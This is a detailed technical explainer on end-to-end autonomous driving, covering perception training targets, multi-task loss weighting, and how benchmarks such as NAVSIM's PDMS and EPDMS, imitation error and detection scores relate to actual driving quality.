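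A wrong assumption about height causes a more persistent error. A 1.2-metre child at 40 metres is 30 pixels tall in the image. A network that relied on height alone and assumed a 1.7-metre adult would estimate the distance as 57 metres, and its estimates would stay 42% too long as the car approached. A planner braking gently from 30 miles per hour, at 3 metres per second squared, would start at an estimated distance of 30 metres, when the child was really 21 metres away. The car would then have to brake at about 4.2 metres per second squared, which would jolt the passenger but still avoid the child. If the planner had instead left braking until the last possible moment, the car could not brake any harder to make up for the error.

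Networks can also use other cues, such as the point where the feet meet the road. Li and colleagues found that their detector's better depth estimates were usually where objects touched the ground. Measured errors are still much larger than one pixel would suggest. If Abualhanud and Mehltretter's average error of 18.5% applied to the pedestrian at 40 metres, her position would be off by 7.4 metres. However, that average covers all surfaces out to 200 metres, so it is weak evidence about pedestrians in particular.

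### Drivable space and occupancy

For drivable space, the network predicts whether the car could drive in each cell of the BEV map. Philion and Fidler take the targets from the nuScenes street map, which they shift and rotate to match the car's recorded position. They make a similar grid for vehicles by projecting the labelled boxes onto the ground. The loss is again binary cross-entropy, with one term for each cell. They multiply the loss for missed lane cells by five.

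Common surfaces easily dominate such a loss. A pedestrian covers one or two of the grid's 40,000 cells, so a network that never predicts pedestrians is right almost everywhere. For road users, ST-P3 therefore counts only the cells with the largest errors. Pedestrians were still by far its weakest category. Hu and colleagues scored each category by dividing the area where prediction and label overlap by the total area that either covers. Drivable area scored 76%, lanes and vehicles about 40% each, and pedestrians 14%. If a pedestrian covers a single cell, a prediction that is one cell off doesn't overlap the label at all.

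A planner can use such grids to rule out paths that leave the road or hit something. But a yes-or-no label for "drivable" doesn't distinguish what is possible from what is permitted. The giant puddle in Elluswamy's example is in the drivable area, and so is the oncoming lane beside it. A level grass verge is excluded, although steering onto it may be the best way to avoid a child. The label also can't show that the car may enter a junction on green but not on red.

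A detector trained on a fixed list of classes has no label for a mattress on the motorway, and training may even teach it to treat the mattress as background. An occupancy network instead predicts whether anything, of any class, fills each small cube of space, or voxel. Tesla's Elluswamy (2023), in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote*, called this approach "robust to ontology errors", or mistakes in the list of classes. Tesla's network also predicted how the contents of each voxel would move. The research benchmark *Occ3D* (2023) also requires the class of each filled voxel, and labels anything outside its list as "General Objects". In its nuScenes version the voxels are 40 centimetres wide, according to *OccGen* (2024), so a standing adult is four or five voxels high.

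A scene has millions of voxels, far too many to label by hand. *SurroundOcc* (2023) describes how to build the labels from lidar readings and existing annotations. The method merges readings from many moments into one dense cloud of points, handles moving objects separately so that they don't smear, and fills the remaining holes by reconstructing surfaces. *Vision-based 3D occupancy prediction in autonomous driving* (2024) explains that developers commonly assign each voxel the most frequent class among the labelled lidar points inside it.

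In some datasets, the resulting labels show trails of falsely occupied space behind moving objects, according to *Grid-Centric Traffic Scenario Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2023). Developers also need to mask out regions that no sensor could see, or they would train the network to guess. The labels still depend on a list of known classes, which occupancy was meant to avoid. Developers use boxes around objects in those classes to separate moving objects from the background, so an unlisted object that moves, such as a rolling tyre, could still leave a trail.

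Occupancy also omits what things are made of. Elluswamy's examples were smoke, which fills space although a car can drive through it, and sheets of paper flying across the road.

### Pedestrians and vehicles

For a planner, it matters that a filled voxel belongs to a person who may start walking. Detection targets therefore describe each road user as one object with a class, a position and a velocity. In Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseDrive*, a joint system that plans from a list of objects without building a BEV map, each box consists of eleven numbers:

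x, y, z, ln w, ln h, ln l, sin(yaw), cos(yaw), v_x, v_y, v_z

The training targets for each object's box are its position, the logarithms of its width, height and length, the sine and cosine of the direction it faces, and its velocity. Using logarithms makes a 10% error in size count equally for a pedestrian and a lorry. Using the sine and cosine avoids a false jump between 359 and 0 degrees. In nuScenes, human annotators drew the boxes, and velocities are calculated from how each box moves between labelled frames.

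SparseDrive starts with 900 candidate boxes, and a matching algorithm pairs each real object with one of them. For the matched candidates, the box loss is L1, the sum of the absolute errors in the numbers. For the class, Sun and colleagues use focal loss, which in its basic form is

−(1 − p)^γ · log p

where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer and γ is usually 2. At p = 0.9, the factor in front cuts the ordinary cross-entropy to a hundredth. Most of the 900 candidates are plainly empty, and without this factor their many small losses could drown out the few that concern a real pedestrian.

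The planner can then check possible paths against the boxes. SparseDrive generates several paths and gives a score of zero to any that would collide with another road user's predicted position.

A box doesn't record posture or gaze. A woman leaning forward with one foot off the kerb can have the same eleven numbers as one who is waiting and looking at her phone. *GaussianAD* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) criticises systems that plan from boxes and map elements for discarding information such as human poses, traffic lights and irregular obstacles. Because boxes can miss obstacles, Sun and colleagues also give their planner a coarse summary of the front camera's features.

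### Lanes and traffic lights

SparseDrive represents each piece of the road layout as a line of 20 points, classed as a lane divider, road boundary or pedestrian crossing. The losses are similar to those for boxes. A planner can use these lines to determine which part of the drivable area belongs to its own lane.

Lanes are harder to define than cars. They run for long distances, fork, merge and disappear behind other vehicles, and Elluswamy noted that even people can't always agree on whether they are looking at one lane or two. A network trained to minimise its average error on such a scene may predict something like one and a half lanes, which is never correct. Tesla's 2023 network instead built the lanes piece by piece, as a language model generates a sentence word by word, so it could predict either one lane or two.

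A network has to predict a traffic light's colour and which lanes the light applies to. Research systems often leave this out. *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang and colleagues) lists traffic light and sign detection among possible tasks, but its system, UniAD, has modules only for tracking, mapping, motion forecasting, occupancy and planning. ST-P3 has no traffic light target either. Its planner adjusts the path using features from the front camera, and has to learn what a red light means from when the human driver stops and starts.

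### Forecasts of what others will do

The label for a forecast is what happened next in the recording, so producing it takes little extra work once the objects have been tracked. SparseDrive predicts twelve future positions for each road user, at half-second intervals.

A recording shows only one possible outcome. Suppose two identical pedestrians stand at a kerb, and one walks 3 metres into the road while the other stays put. A network that outputs a single forecast and minimises its average squared error will predict 1.5 metres, which is wrong for both. SparseDrive therefore outputs six forecasts per road user and trains only the closest one to match the recording, a method called winner-takes-all. A separate focal loss trains the network to predict which of the six is most likely.

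ST-P3 instead forecasts future BEV grids, and gives predictions further ahead exponentially less weight because they are more uncertain. In testing, Hu, Chen and colleagues counted only vehicles that had already appeared in earlier frames, since a network can't forecast a vehicle that hasn't appeared yet. It can't forecast the pedestrian hidden behind a parked van either, so a planner needs another way to learn to slow down beside the van.

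### Automatic labelling

Drawing boxes by hand is practical for 1,000 short drives but not for a commercial fleet. In 2023, Tesla addressed this by combining video from several cars that had passed through the same place. Software aligned the trips and reconstructed the scene in 3D, then large networks that didn't have to run in real time traced the lanes and marked the traffic lights. Elluswamy said this produced millions of lane labels, and the traffic light labels, which included shape, colour and relevance, needed no human input.

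Unlike the network in the car, such software can use later frames and other cars' views. A lane marking hidden by a lorry on one trip may be visible on the next. But the software's mistakes also become training targets, so if it misses a faint marking on every trip, the loss will penalise the network for detecting it.

Developers can also train on data with missing labels. Zheng and colleagues set the weight of a perception loss to zero when its labels are missing, so drives with only a recorded path can still be used for training.

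### When targets compete

Because the targets share a backbone, adding one task can make the network worse at another, which is called negative transfer. SparseDrive may be an example. It scored between 55% and 56% on mapping, while MapTR, which was built only for mapping, scored 58.7%. Sun and colleagues list this shortfall as a limitation, but the two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the extra tasks caused it.

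The conflict is easiest to see in the gradients. In a backbone with only two parameters, the gradient of the path loss might be (2, 0) and that of the depth loss (−1, 2). Their dot product is −2, and the negative sign means that the two tasks conflict. Each training step moves the parameters against the sum of the gradients, (1, 2). The path loss then falls in proportion to the dot product of (2, 0) and (1, 2), which is 2. Without the depth loss, this product would be 4, so the depth loss halves the reduction in path loss.

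Gradient surgery removes the part of one gradient that opposes another:

g_depth − (g_depth · g_path / |g_path|²) · g_path = (−1, 2) + ½ · (2, 0) = (0, 2)

The new sum is (2, 2), and progress on the path is back to 4. In its usual form, the method treats all tasks alike, so it also trims the path gradient against depth. Engineers who care most about the path would have to trim only the other tasks' gradients. The method also takes more computing time because the program needs a separate gradient for each task.

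A simpler option is to change the weights. Most developers set them by hand, but Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2018), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, let the network learn them. For squared-error losses, their formula is

L = Σ [ L_i / (2σ_i²) + log σ_i ]

where σ_i is a learned estimate of how noisy task i is. A large σ_i reduces the task's weight, and the log term stops the network from escaping every loss by making all the σ_i enormous. For a given L_i, the total is lowest when σ_i² equals L_i, so the weight settles near 1/(2L_i). A task with a squared error of 4 gets a weight of 0.125, and one with an error of 0.25 gets a weight of 2. This removes the problem of units, because the weight adapts to the size of the loss.

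But a task's noise is a poor measure of its importance. Pedestrians' next moves are hard to predict, so this method tends to give that task a low weight, even though few errors are more dangerous. ST-P3 uses learned weights of this general kind for its forecasting and planning losses.

### SparseDrive's recipe

Sun and colleagues set their weights by hand:

| What the network predicts | Loss | Weight |
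|---|---|---|
| Class of each road user | Focal | 2 |
| Box of each road user | L1 | 0.25 |
| Class of each map line | Focal | 1 |
| Points of each map line | L1 | 10 |
| Depth | L1 | 0.2 |
| Which forecast is most likely | Focal | 0.2 |
| Forecast positions | L1 | 0.2 |
| Which planned path is best | Focal | 0.5 |
| Planned positions | L1 | 1 |
| The car's own speed, acceleration, turning rate and steering | L1 | 1 |

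SparseDrive trains in two stages. In the first, the network learns only perception, which takes the smaller version 100 passes through the data and 18 hours on eight graphics cards. The second adds forecasting and planning for 10 more passes, or 2 hours, with no parameters frozen. This trains the system end to end, but the path error affects the backbone only in the last tenth of the training time. UniAD also trains perception first, because the joint stage then converges faster.

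SparseDrive uses a depth loss to make perception training more stable. Its planner doesn't depend on the depth estimates, because the model gets image features by projecting points from each candidate box into the images, without lifting the features into a grid. Lift, Splat, Shoot does use depth to lift features into a grid, and removing it would leave the planner without a map.

The training target in the last row of the table helps keep the planner from using the car's own motion as a shortcut, as ChauffeurNet learned to do. Sun and colleagues train the network to estimate the car's speed, and they give the planner the estimate from the previous frame instead of the recorded speed.

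## How are safety, comfort and progress turned into planning objectives?

A network that locates every pedestrian correctly can still plan a bad path. To train and test the planner itself, engineers need a planning objective, a number they can use to rank paths. The simplest is the distance between the planned path and the one a human drove. Others combine hand-written tests for collisions, comfort and progress.

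### Distance from the human path

Imitation error is usually the average distance between the planned and recorded positions at the same moments. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second (22 miles per hour) approaches a pedestrian standing 17 metres ahead. The human driver brakes evenly at 3.3 metres per second squared and stops 2 metres short of her. One plan brakes at 2.8 and hits her at about 5 miles per hour. Another brakes at 4.0 and stops 4.5 metres short. If positions are compared every half second for three seconds, the plan that hits her has an error of about 1 metre and the plan that stops early has an error of 1.2 metres, so this measure ranks the collision above the safe stop. A third plan, which moves into an empty neighbouring lane, could be safe and still have an error of several metres.

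In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well imitation error predicts driving quality. They trained a varied set of networks in a simulator to predict a steering angle from camera images, while a scripted expert handled the accelerator and brakes. They compared each network's error on recorded drives with its closed-loop driving, measured by completed trips and the distance between infractions such as collisions or driving on the pavement. The correlation was surprisingly weak. A network with a very low error could be "catastrophically bad at actual driving", and two networks with identical errors could drive very differently.

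Average steering error can be a poor guide to how well a network drives, partly because it ignores the order of the errors. Suppose two networks both steer 1 degree wrong in every frame, so their average error is the same. Each drives at 10 metres per second in a car with 2.7 metres between its front and rear axles. The car whose errors alternate between left and right wobbles slightly, while the car whose errors all go left drifts almost 3 metres in three seconds and leaves its lane. Codevilla and colleagues tried measures that weight errors by speed or add them up over time, and some of their alternatives correlated over 60% better with driving than squared error did. Testing on images from side-facing cameras also helped, probably because these resemble what a car sees after it has strayed. The experiment covered only steering, so it is weaker evidence about braking.

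Two studies in 2023 exposed a further weakness on nuScenes. A small network called AD-MLP received data on the car's own motion but no camera images, yet *NAVSIM* (2024) notes that its imitation errors were as low as those of the best published systems. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* explained much of this result. About 75% of nuScenes scenes involve simple straight driving, where the car's speed and heading nearly determine its position three seconds later. Most nuScenes planners also receive a turn command that researchers derived from the end of the human's path, which reveals part of the path the planner is supposed to predict.

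Planners with cameras can take the same shortcut, which *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* criticises as driving "by inertia". The paper, from late 2025, still uses imitation error on nuScenes as one of its main measures.

More data doesn't remove the problem either. In an October 2025 talk, *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), Elluswamy said that a network trained on large amounts of human driving can have open-loop results that "look amazing" but don't carry over to how the car drives. He called evaluation the hardest of the three problems he discussed, ahead of input size and debugging.

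### A score built from simulated tests

The NAVSIM benchmark replaces the comparison with a short simulation. The planner receives real sensor data from one moment and outputs a path for the next four seconds. A simulator then moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. It also runs five tests. NAVSIM takes most of this from an earlier simulator, nuPlan. The resulting score is called the PDM Score (PDMS), after the Predictive Driver Model, a rule-based planner.

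| Test | What the simulator checks | Role in the score |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1 | Multiplies everything |
| Drivable-area compliance (DAC) | 0 if the car leaves the road, otherwise 1 | Multiplies everything |
| Time to collision (TTC) | 0 if the car would hit something within a set time by holding its speed and heading, otherwise 1 | Weight 5 |
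| Ego progress (EP) | Distance along the route, as a share of what the rule-based planner could safely cover | Weight 5 |
| Comfort (C) | 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within limits, otherwise 0 | Weight 2 |

The formula is

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

Here are four plans for the same scene:

| Plan | NC | DAC | TTC | C | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth and fast, but passes too close to another car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
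| Brakes hard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Leaves the road | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Stands still | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 |

The hard-braking plan scores higher than the near miss, as most people would want. But the near miss ties with standing still, because failing the time-to-collision test lowers the score as much as making no progress. Failing the comfort test lowers it as much as losing 40% of the possible progress. The weights come from the rule-based planner and nuPlan's 2023 competition. NAVSIM's developers found that using equal weights didn't change the order of the top three entries in their own 2024 competition. This suggests that rankings of finished planners may not depend much on the weights, but a planner trained on the score could still learn to drive differently under other weights.

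The formula applies to each scene separately, and *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) warns that putting average test results into it gives the wrong answer. For TransFuser, a planner that combines camera and lidar data, the averages give 80, but the actual score is 84. Plans that fail one test often fail others, so the failures fall in fewer scenes than you would expect from the averages.

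The choice of scenes matters as much as the formula. On unfiltered data, a car that held its speed and heading scored 79 out of 100, against 91 for human drivers. NAVSIM's developers therefore removed the scenes where this simple rule did well, along with those where the human scored badly. On the remaining test scenes, called navtest, the simple rule scored 21. A planner that knew only the car's own motion and the direction of its route scored 66, planners with cameras about 84, and humans 95. In January 2026, *Driving on Registers* reported 94.6 for a camera-based planner, against 94.8 for humans.

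A near-human PDMS doesn't show that a planner drives almost as well as a human. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the planner produces only one plan per scene and that other traffic never reacts, so PDMS doesn't measure long-horizon driving. The score also leaves out traffic lights and stop signs. Because recorded traffic can't brake for the simulated car, NAVSIM doesn't count most collisions from behind. This exemption keeps planners from losing points for slowing more than the human driver did, but it also lets a planner brake sharply for no reason without being penalized when another car hits it from behind.

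There is evidence that PDMS is a better proxy than imitation error. NAVSIM's developers ran 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator and compared the results with both kinds of open-loop score. PDMS correlated better with closed-loop driving for every type of planner. However, these planners received the true positions of other road users instead of camera images. Most of the tests in PDMS also come from the closed-loop score, so the two scores measure similar things. The experiment shows that a four-second simulation helps predict the result of a fifteen-second one, but not that a trip with a high score is safe on a real road or pleasant for the passenger.

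### Comfort limits and what passengers feel

The comfort test compares acceleration and jerk with fixed limits. nuPlan's published code allows up to 2.4 metres per second squared when speeding up, 4.05 when braking, and a jerk of 4.13 metres per second cubed along the direction of travel. The second plan in the pedestrian example brakes at 4.0, which is just within the braking limit.

Passengers seem to want gentler acceleration. Hoberock's *A Survey of Longitudinal Acceleration Comfort Studies in Ground Transportation Vehicles* (1977) put the acceptable range at about 1.1 to 1.5 metres per second squared. Much of that research concerned public transport, where some people stand, so car passengers may accept more, but a car can brake more than twice as hard as that and still get a full comfort score. This may explain why nearly every planner in NAVSIM's first comparison scored 100% on comfort,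 though the developers' explanation is that planners learn smooth driving from humans. Either way, the comfort score does little to distinguish between those planners.

Motion sickness depends on rhythm as well as force. Golding, Mueller and Gresty reported in 2001 that back-and-forth motion is most sickening at around 0.2 cycles per second, or one cycle every five seconds. Suppose a planner keeps slightly speeding up and slowing down at this rhythm, with a peak acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. The speed varies by only 0.8 metres per second either way, and the jerk peaks at

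2π × 0.2 × 1 = 1.3 metres per second cubed

Both values are well within nuPlan's limits. A four-second simulation also ends before the first cycle is complete. A car could therefore get a perfect comfort score and still make its passengers ill over a twenty-minute trip.

Comfort can also conflict with safety. In Elluswamy's example of a Tesla that braked before the car ahead hit a barrier, the system requested a deceleration of about 4 metres per second squared. Slightly firmer braking would have failed nuPlan's comfort test, and PDMS would have deducted two points out of twelve. That deduction seems acceptable when the braking avoids a crash and less so when it responds to a false alarm, but the comfort test applies the same limit in both cases.

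### What the extended score adds

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, describe the second version of NAVSIM and its Extended PDM Score (EPDMS):

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·LK + 2·HC + 2·EC) / 16

Two of the new terms can reduce the whole score to zero: driving-direction compliance (DDC), which penalises driving the wrong way, and traffic-light compliance (TLC), which penalises running a red light. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) explains that lane keeping (LK) penalises staying too far from the lane's centre for an extended time, except at junctions. History comfort (HC) replaces the old comfort test. Extended comfort (EC) compares plans made at successive moments and fails the planner if acceleration or jerk changes too much between them.

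The new terms can also reverse the ranking of the two plans. Under PDMS, the hard-braking plan was clearly better. Now it scores 10.5/16, or 0.66, if it fails both comfort tests, while the smooth plan with a near miss scores 11/16, or 0.69, if it passes everything else. Nobody had to decide that comfort should outweigh a near miss, because the change follows from splitting comfort into two tests while leaving the weight on time to collision at 5.

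Cao and colleagues also added a filter that cancels a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This avoids penalising a planner for briefly crossing into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, or for an error in the map. But it would also cancel the penalty for running a red light if the human ran it too. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide important failures, since human driving "is not always a gold standard for safety".

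The other large change is a second stage that tests recovery. After scoring the first plan, the benchmark gives the planner synthetic camera images from positions near where that plan would have ended, up to 2 metres to either side of the human's position. It scores a new four-second plan from each position and gives the most weight to the plans that start closest to the first plan's endpoint. The final score is the first-stage score multiplied by this weighted average. A planner that drives well only from positions on the human's path therefore loses points.

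Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with closed-loop driving in nuPlan, compared with 0.83 for a single stage. But Cao and colleagues left out traffic-light compliance, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan can't measure them in closed-loop driving. The result therefore supports the second stage but provides no evidence about most of the new tests. They also don't claim that the score correlates with driving on real roads.

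On the public leaderboard for navhard, a set of difficult scenes, some planners score highly despite a rough or slow ride. In March 2026, Latent TransFuser, an early camera-based planner, had an EPDMS of 25.1 and passed the extended comfort test in 79% of the original scenes. SimScale, a much newer entry, scored 53.2 but passed the test in only 28%. ZTRS, which does not learn by imitating human drivers, scored 48.1 but made less progress than Latent TransFuser, 67% against 84%. The newer planners avoid far more collisions and departures from the road, and the formula rewards this more than it penalises lost comfort or progress. However, DrivoR, the planner in *Driving on Registers*, scored 54.5 and still passed the extended comfort test in 70% of the original scenes, although only in 45% of the synthetic ones.

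Published EPDMS values are easy to misread. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same planner scored 91.9 on navtest and 35.8 on navhard. Cao and colleagues discourage reporting EPDMS on navtest without the second stage. *DriveFuture* (2026) notes that some published values predate a correction to the human filter, so they aren't comparable with later ones.

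### Training a planner on the score

Most of these tests give only pass or fail, and moving a path by a centimetre usually doesn't change the result, so a planner can't easily learn from them by following a gradient. *Hydra-MDP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training a network to predict the test results. The system won NAVSIM's 2024 competition.

They first sampled 700,000 paths from human driving and grouped them into 8,192 typical ones. They then simulated all of them in each of about 103,000 training scenes, which made more than 800 million simulated paths, and recorded how each did on each test. These simulations use the labelled positions of other road users, which are available only for recorded data. The network receives only camera and lidar data and has to predict the test results from that.

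For each path and test, the loss is binary cross-entropy, as for depth bins, with the simulated result as the correct answer. A separate imitation loss gives each path i a target probability that falls with its distance from the human's path:

y_i = exp(−distance_i²) / Σ exp(−distance_j²)

The simulated results give the network far more information than a single recording of a human's path does, because they show what would have happened on neighbouring paths, such as whether driving half a metre to the left would have hit the parked van.

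On the road, the network predicts all the results and selects the path with the lowest cost:

cost = −[w₁ · log(imitation) + w₂ · log NC + w₃ · log DAC + w₄ · log(5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP)]

Li and colleagues chose the weights by trying many combinations. The best ones gave imitation a weight of only 0.01 to 0.1, compared with 1 to 10 for the last term. Their results on navtest show the effect of each step:

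| Training and selection | PDMS |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 80.9 |
| Predicting the single overall score | 80.2 |
| Predicting each test separately | 83.0 |
| The same, with tuned weights | 85.7 |
| The same, also predicting progress as a continuous value | 86.5 |
| Three versions combined, with larger image networks | 91.0 |

Training on the overall score did slightly worse than imitation alone. Li and colleagues attribute this to the score's irregular distribution. Another likely reason is that a path can score zero either for hitting a cyclist or for crossing a kerb, and separate results distinguish these cases while the overall score doesn't.

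A more traditional approach uses the system's own perception outputs to reject bad paths after planning. With a smaller set of 4,096 paths, this raised the imitation planner's score from 79.7 to 79.9, while learning the test results instead raised it to 82.6. The perception outputs contain errors, and a separate checking step can't teach the planner to correct for them.

Much of Hydra-MDP's improvement is on the test itself, because it trains on the same formula that NAVSIM uses to evaluate it. Li and colleagues also left out the driving-direction test because of a software problem, so no training score directly penalised driving the wrong way. The planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* learns to predict driving direction even though that has no weight in PDMS. Other researchers use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the planner can exploit any gap in the tests.

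### How much crash risk does a score permit?

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight sanity checks for reward functions. One is whether the reward ranks a successful trip above standing still, and standing still above a crash. Others look for loopholes, missing considerations and rewards designed by trial and error. The team applied the checks to published research on reinforcement learning for driving and found flaws almost everywhere.

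In one check, Knox and colleagues calculated how often a car could crash and still earn as much reward as a parked car. Suppose a reward gives one point per mile and subtracts 100 points per crash. A car that crashes every 101 miles then earns more than a parked one. Human drivers have about one reported crash per 526,000 miles, according to the American figures that Kalra and Paddock used. The penalty would have to exceed about 526,000 points for a car that crashes that often to earn less than a parked one. The published rewards that Knox and colleagues could convert into a crash rate permitted far more crashes than they estimated for drunk teenage drivers.

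PDMS passes the ordering check, with 0 for a crash, 0.58 for standing still and 1 for an ideal trip, but it can score a risky plan above a safer one that makes slightly less progress. A plan that makes 90% of the possible progress with no chance of a collision scores 11.5/12, or 0.958. A plan that makes full progress but has a probability p of an at-fault collision scores 1 − p on average, which is higher whenever p is below 4.2%. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers about 45 metres in a four-second plan, so taking a 4.2% risk on every plan would lead to a crash about once a kilometre.

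This matters little when NAVSIM ranks finished planners, because each simulated path either hits something or doesn't. It matters more when a planner uses predicted probabilities to choose a path, as Hydra-MDP does. One remedy is to raise the collision penalty, but a very large penalty for a very rare event makes training noisy. A planner that overestimates the risk may also learn to stay still.

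### Ranked rules

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) rank rules instead of weighting them in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. A rulebook is a ranked set of rules, each of which measures how badly a path violates it. One path is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-ranked rule it violates less. If avoiding collisions ranks above comfort and progress, no amount of either can compensate for a collision. The ranking can be partial, so a company or regulator can leave two rules unranked relative to each other and settle their order later for a particular country.

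A rulebook makes it easy to compare the near miss and the hard stop. If keeping a safe distance ranks above comfort, the hard stop is the better choice no matter how many comfort tests there are, so the order of the two couldn't reverse as it does between PDMS and EPDMS.

Strictly ranking objectives causes a problem when risks are small. Driving always carries some chance of a collision, and a parked car carries almost none, so if the top rule is to minimise that chance, the car never sets off. Engineers can treat any risk below a threshold as zero, but choosing the threshold means deciding what crash risk is acceptable, the same decision that Knox and colleagues found implicit in the rewards.

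Elluswamy's giant puddle is also hard to handle with a rulebook. If the rulebook only ranks a rule against driving through puddles and a rule against entering the oncoming lane, the car makes the same choice at every puddle. A third, higher-ranked rule against crossing the line without a clear view would handle this puddle, but the rulebook would need more rules for a shallow puddle, or for one beside a pedestrian who would get soaked.

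### Learning the trade-offs from people

Elluswamy's solution is to let the network learn such trade-offs from human driving data, which he argues teaches it values that match people's own. He says Tesla moved away from separate modules partly because "codifying human values is really difficult". For example, a car must decide how early to brake for an obstacle, since braking too early slows the trip and braking too late is uncomfortable. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as calling these decisions "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophical puzzle about whom a runaway tram should hit.

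The argument is strongest where drivers mostly agree and no law settles the matter, as with the puddle, and weaker where people habitually break the law. Many drivers speed, follow too closely and roll through stop signs, and Tesla has had to recall software that rolled through them too. A network that imitates all drivers also learns from distracted and careless ones, whom the proposed British standard deliberately excludes from its "careful and competent" benchmark.

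Drivers' choices also do not show what passengers want. A driver knows when the car is about to turn or brake, and is less prone to motion sickness than someone reading in the back seat. A planner that copies drivers faithfully may therefore still give passengers too rough a ride.

Tesla's engineers select which of the fleet's recordings to train on, so they could favour careful drivers. But to find careful drivers among millions, they would need a measure of careful driving, such as few hard stops, safe following distances and obeyed speed limits. These measures are also hand-written tests, applied to the training data instead of the planned path.

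## Does a better perception score mean better driving?

Developers also score perception separately from planning by comparing a network's boxes and maps with labels. This is much quicker than testing how the car drives. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, needed about four minutes to score a detector and three days to test driving with it in a simulator. But the score is useful only if detectors that score higher lead to better driving.

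### How the standard scores count errors

The usual score for detection is average precision. The detector gives each box a confidence, and a box counts as correct if it matches a labelled object closely enough. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that it finds. Accepting less confident boxes raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so a perfect detector scores 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over classes such as cars and pedestrians.

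A common test for a match is intersection over union (shared area divided by total area), the overlap score that ST-P3 used for map cells. The same position error lowers this score more for small objects. If a detector places a 4.5-metre car 0.3 metres too far forward, the overlap is 4.2/4.8, or 88%. The same error on a pedestrian with a box 0.6 metres square leaves an overlap of only 33%. With the 70% threshold that Schreier and colleagues used, the car counts as found and the pedestrian as missed.

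The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) avoids this by matching boxes on the distance between their centres. It also gives credit for accuracy:

NDS = ½ · [mAP + average of (1 − min(1, error))]

The average covers errors in the position, size, heading, velocity and other attributes of detected objects. Each error is capped at 1, so a detector whose velocity estimates are off by 1 metre per second on average gets the same velocity score as one whose estimates are off by 10.

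The overlap score for a grid of drivable space doesn't depend on where the errors are. Suppose the labelled area has 10,000 half-metre cells, and the network wrongly adds the 32 cells of a traffic island in the car's path. The overlap is 10,000/10,032, or 99.7%. It would be the same if the network had instead added 32 cells of grass behind the car. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, make the same criticism of overlap between boxes, which measures how well two shapes match, wherever they are.

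### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose two detectors are tested on ten cars and ten pedestrians, with objects counted at any distance. (nuScenes leaves out objects beyond a distance limit set for each class.) Detector A misses one car, parked 60 metres behind the vehicle. Detector B misses one pedestrian, a child standing in the lane 10 metres ahead. Neither makes any other mistake. For the class with the missed object, precision stays at 1 until the curve ends at a recall of 0.9, so average precision is 0.9. For the other class it is 1. Both detectors therefore have an mAP of 0.95.

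Detector A's mistake doesn't affect the drive. With detector B, a car travelling at 20 miles per hour hits the child, although it could have stopped in about 6 metres by braking hard.

If the test had 50 cars, Detector A would lose only 0.01 for its missed car, while B would still lose 0.05. That difference would not reflect how much each miss matters for driving, because B would lose the same 0.05 for missing a pedestrian on the pavement behind the car.

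The same problem affects training. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Interpretable End-to-End Driving Model for Implicit Scene Understanding* that a network trained to find every object wastes much of its capacity on difficult objects that don't affect the car's path.

### Scoring errors by their effect on the plan

One alternative is to run a planner twice, once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's, and compare the plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, use a planner that gives a probability to each place the car might be at each moment over the next few seconds. Their measure, the planning KL-divergence (PKL), adds up how much these probabilities change:

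PKL = Σ D_KL( p(position at t + Δ | labelled objects) ‖ p(position at t + Δ | detected objects) )

The sum runs over the future moments Δ, and the KL-divergence between two distributions P and Q is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

It is zero when the two are identical, and large when Q gives little probability to places that P makes likely.

Suppose, to simplify, that the car can only stop or carry on. If the planner's input includes the child, the probability of stopping is 95%. If the detector misses her, it is 5%. The divergence is 0.95 · ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.95), or 2.65. If missing the parked car changes the probability of stopping only from 5% to 6%, the divergence is about 0.001.

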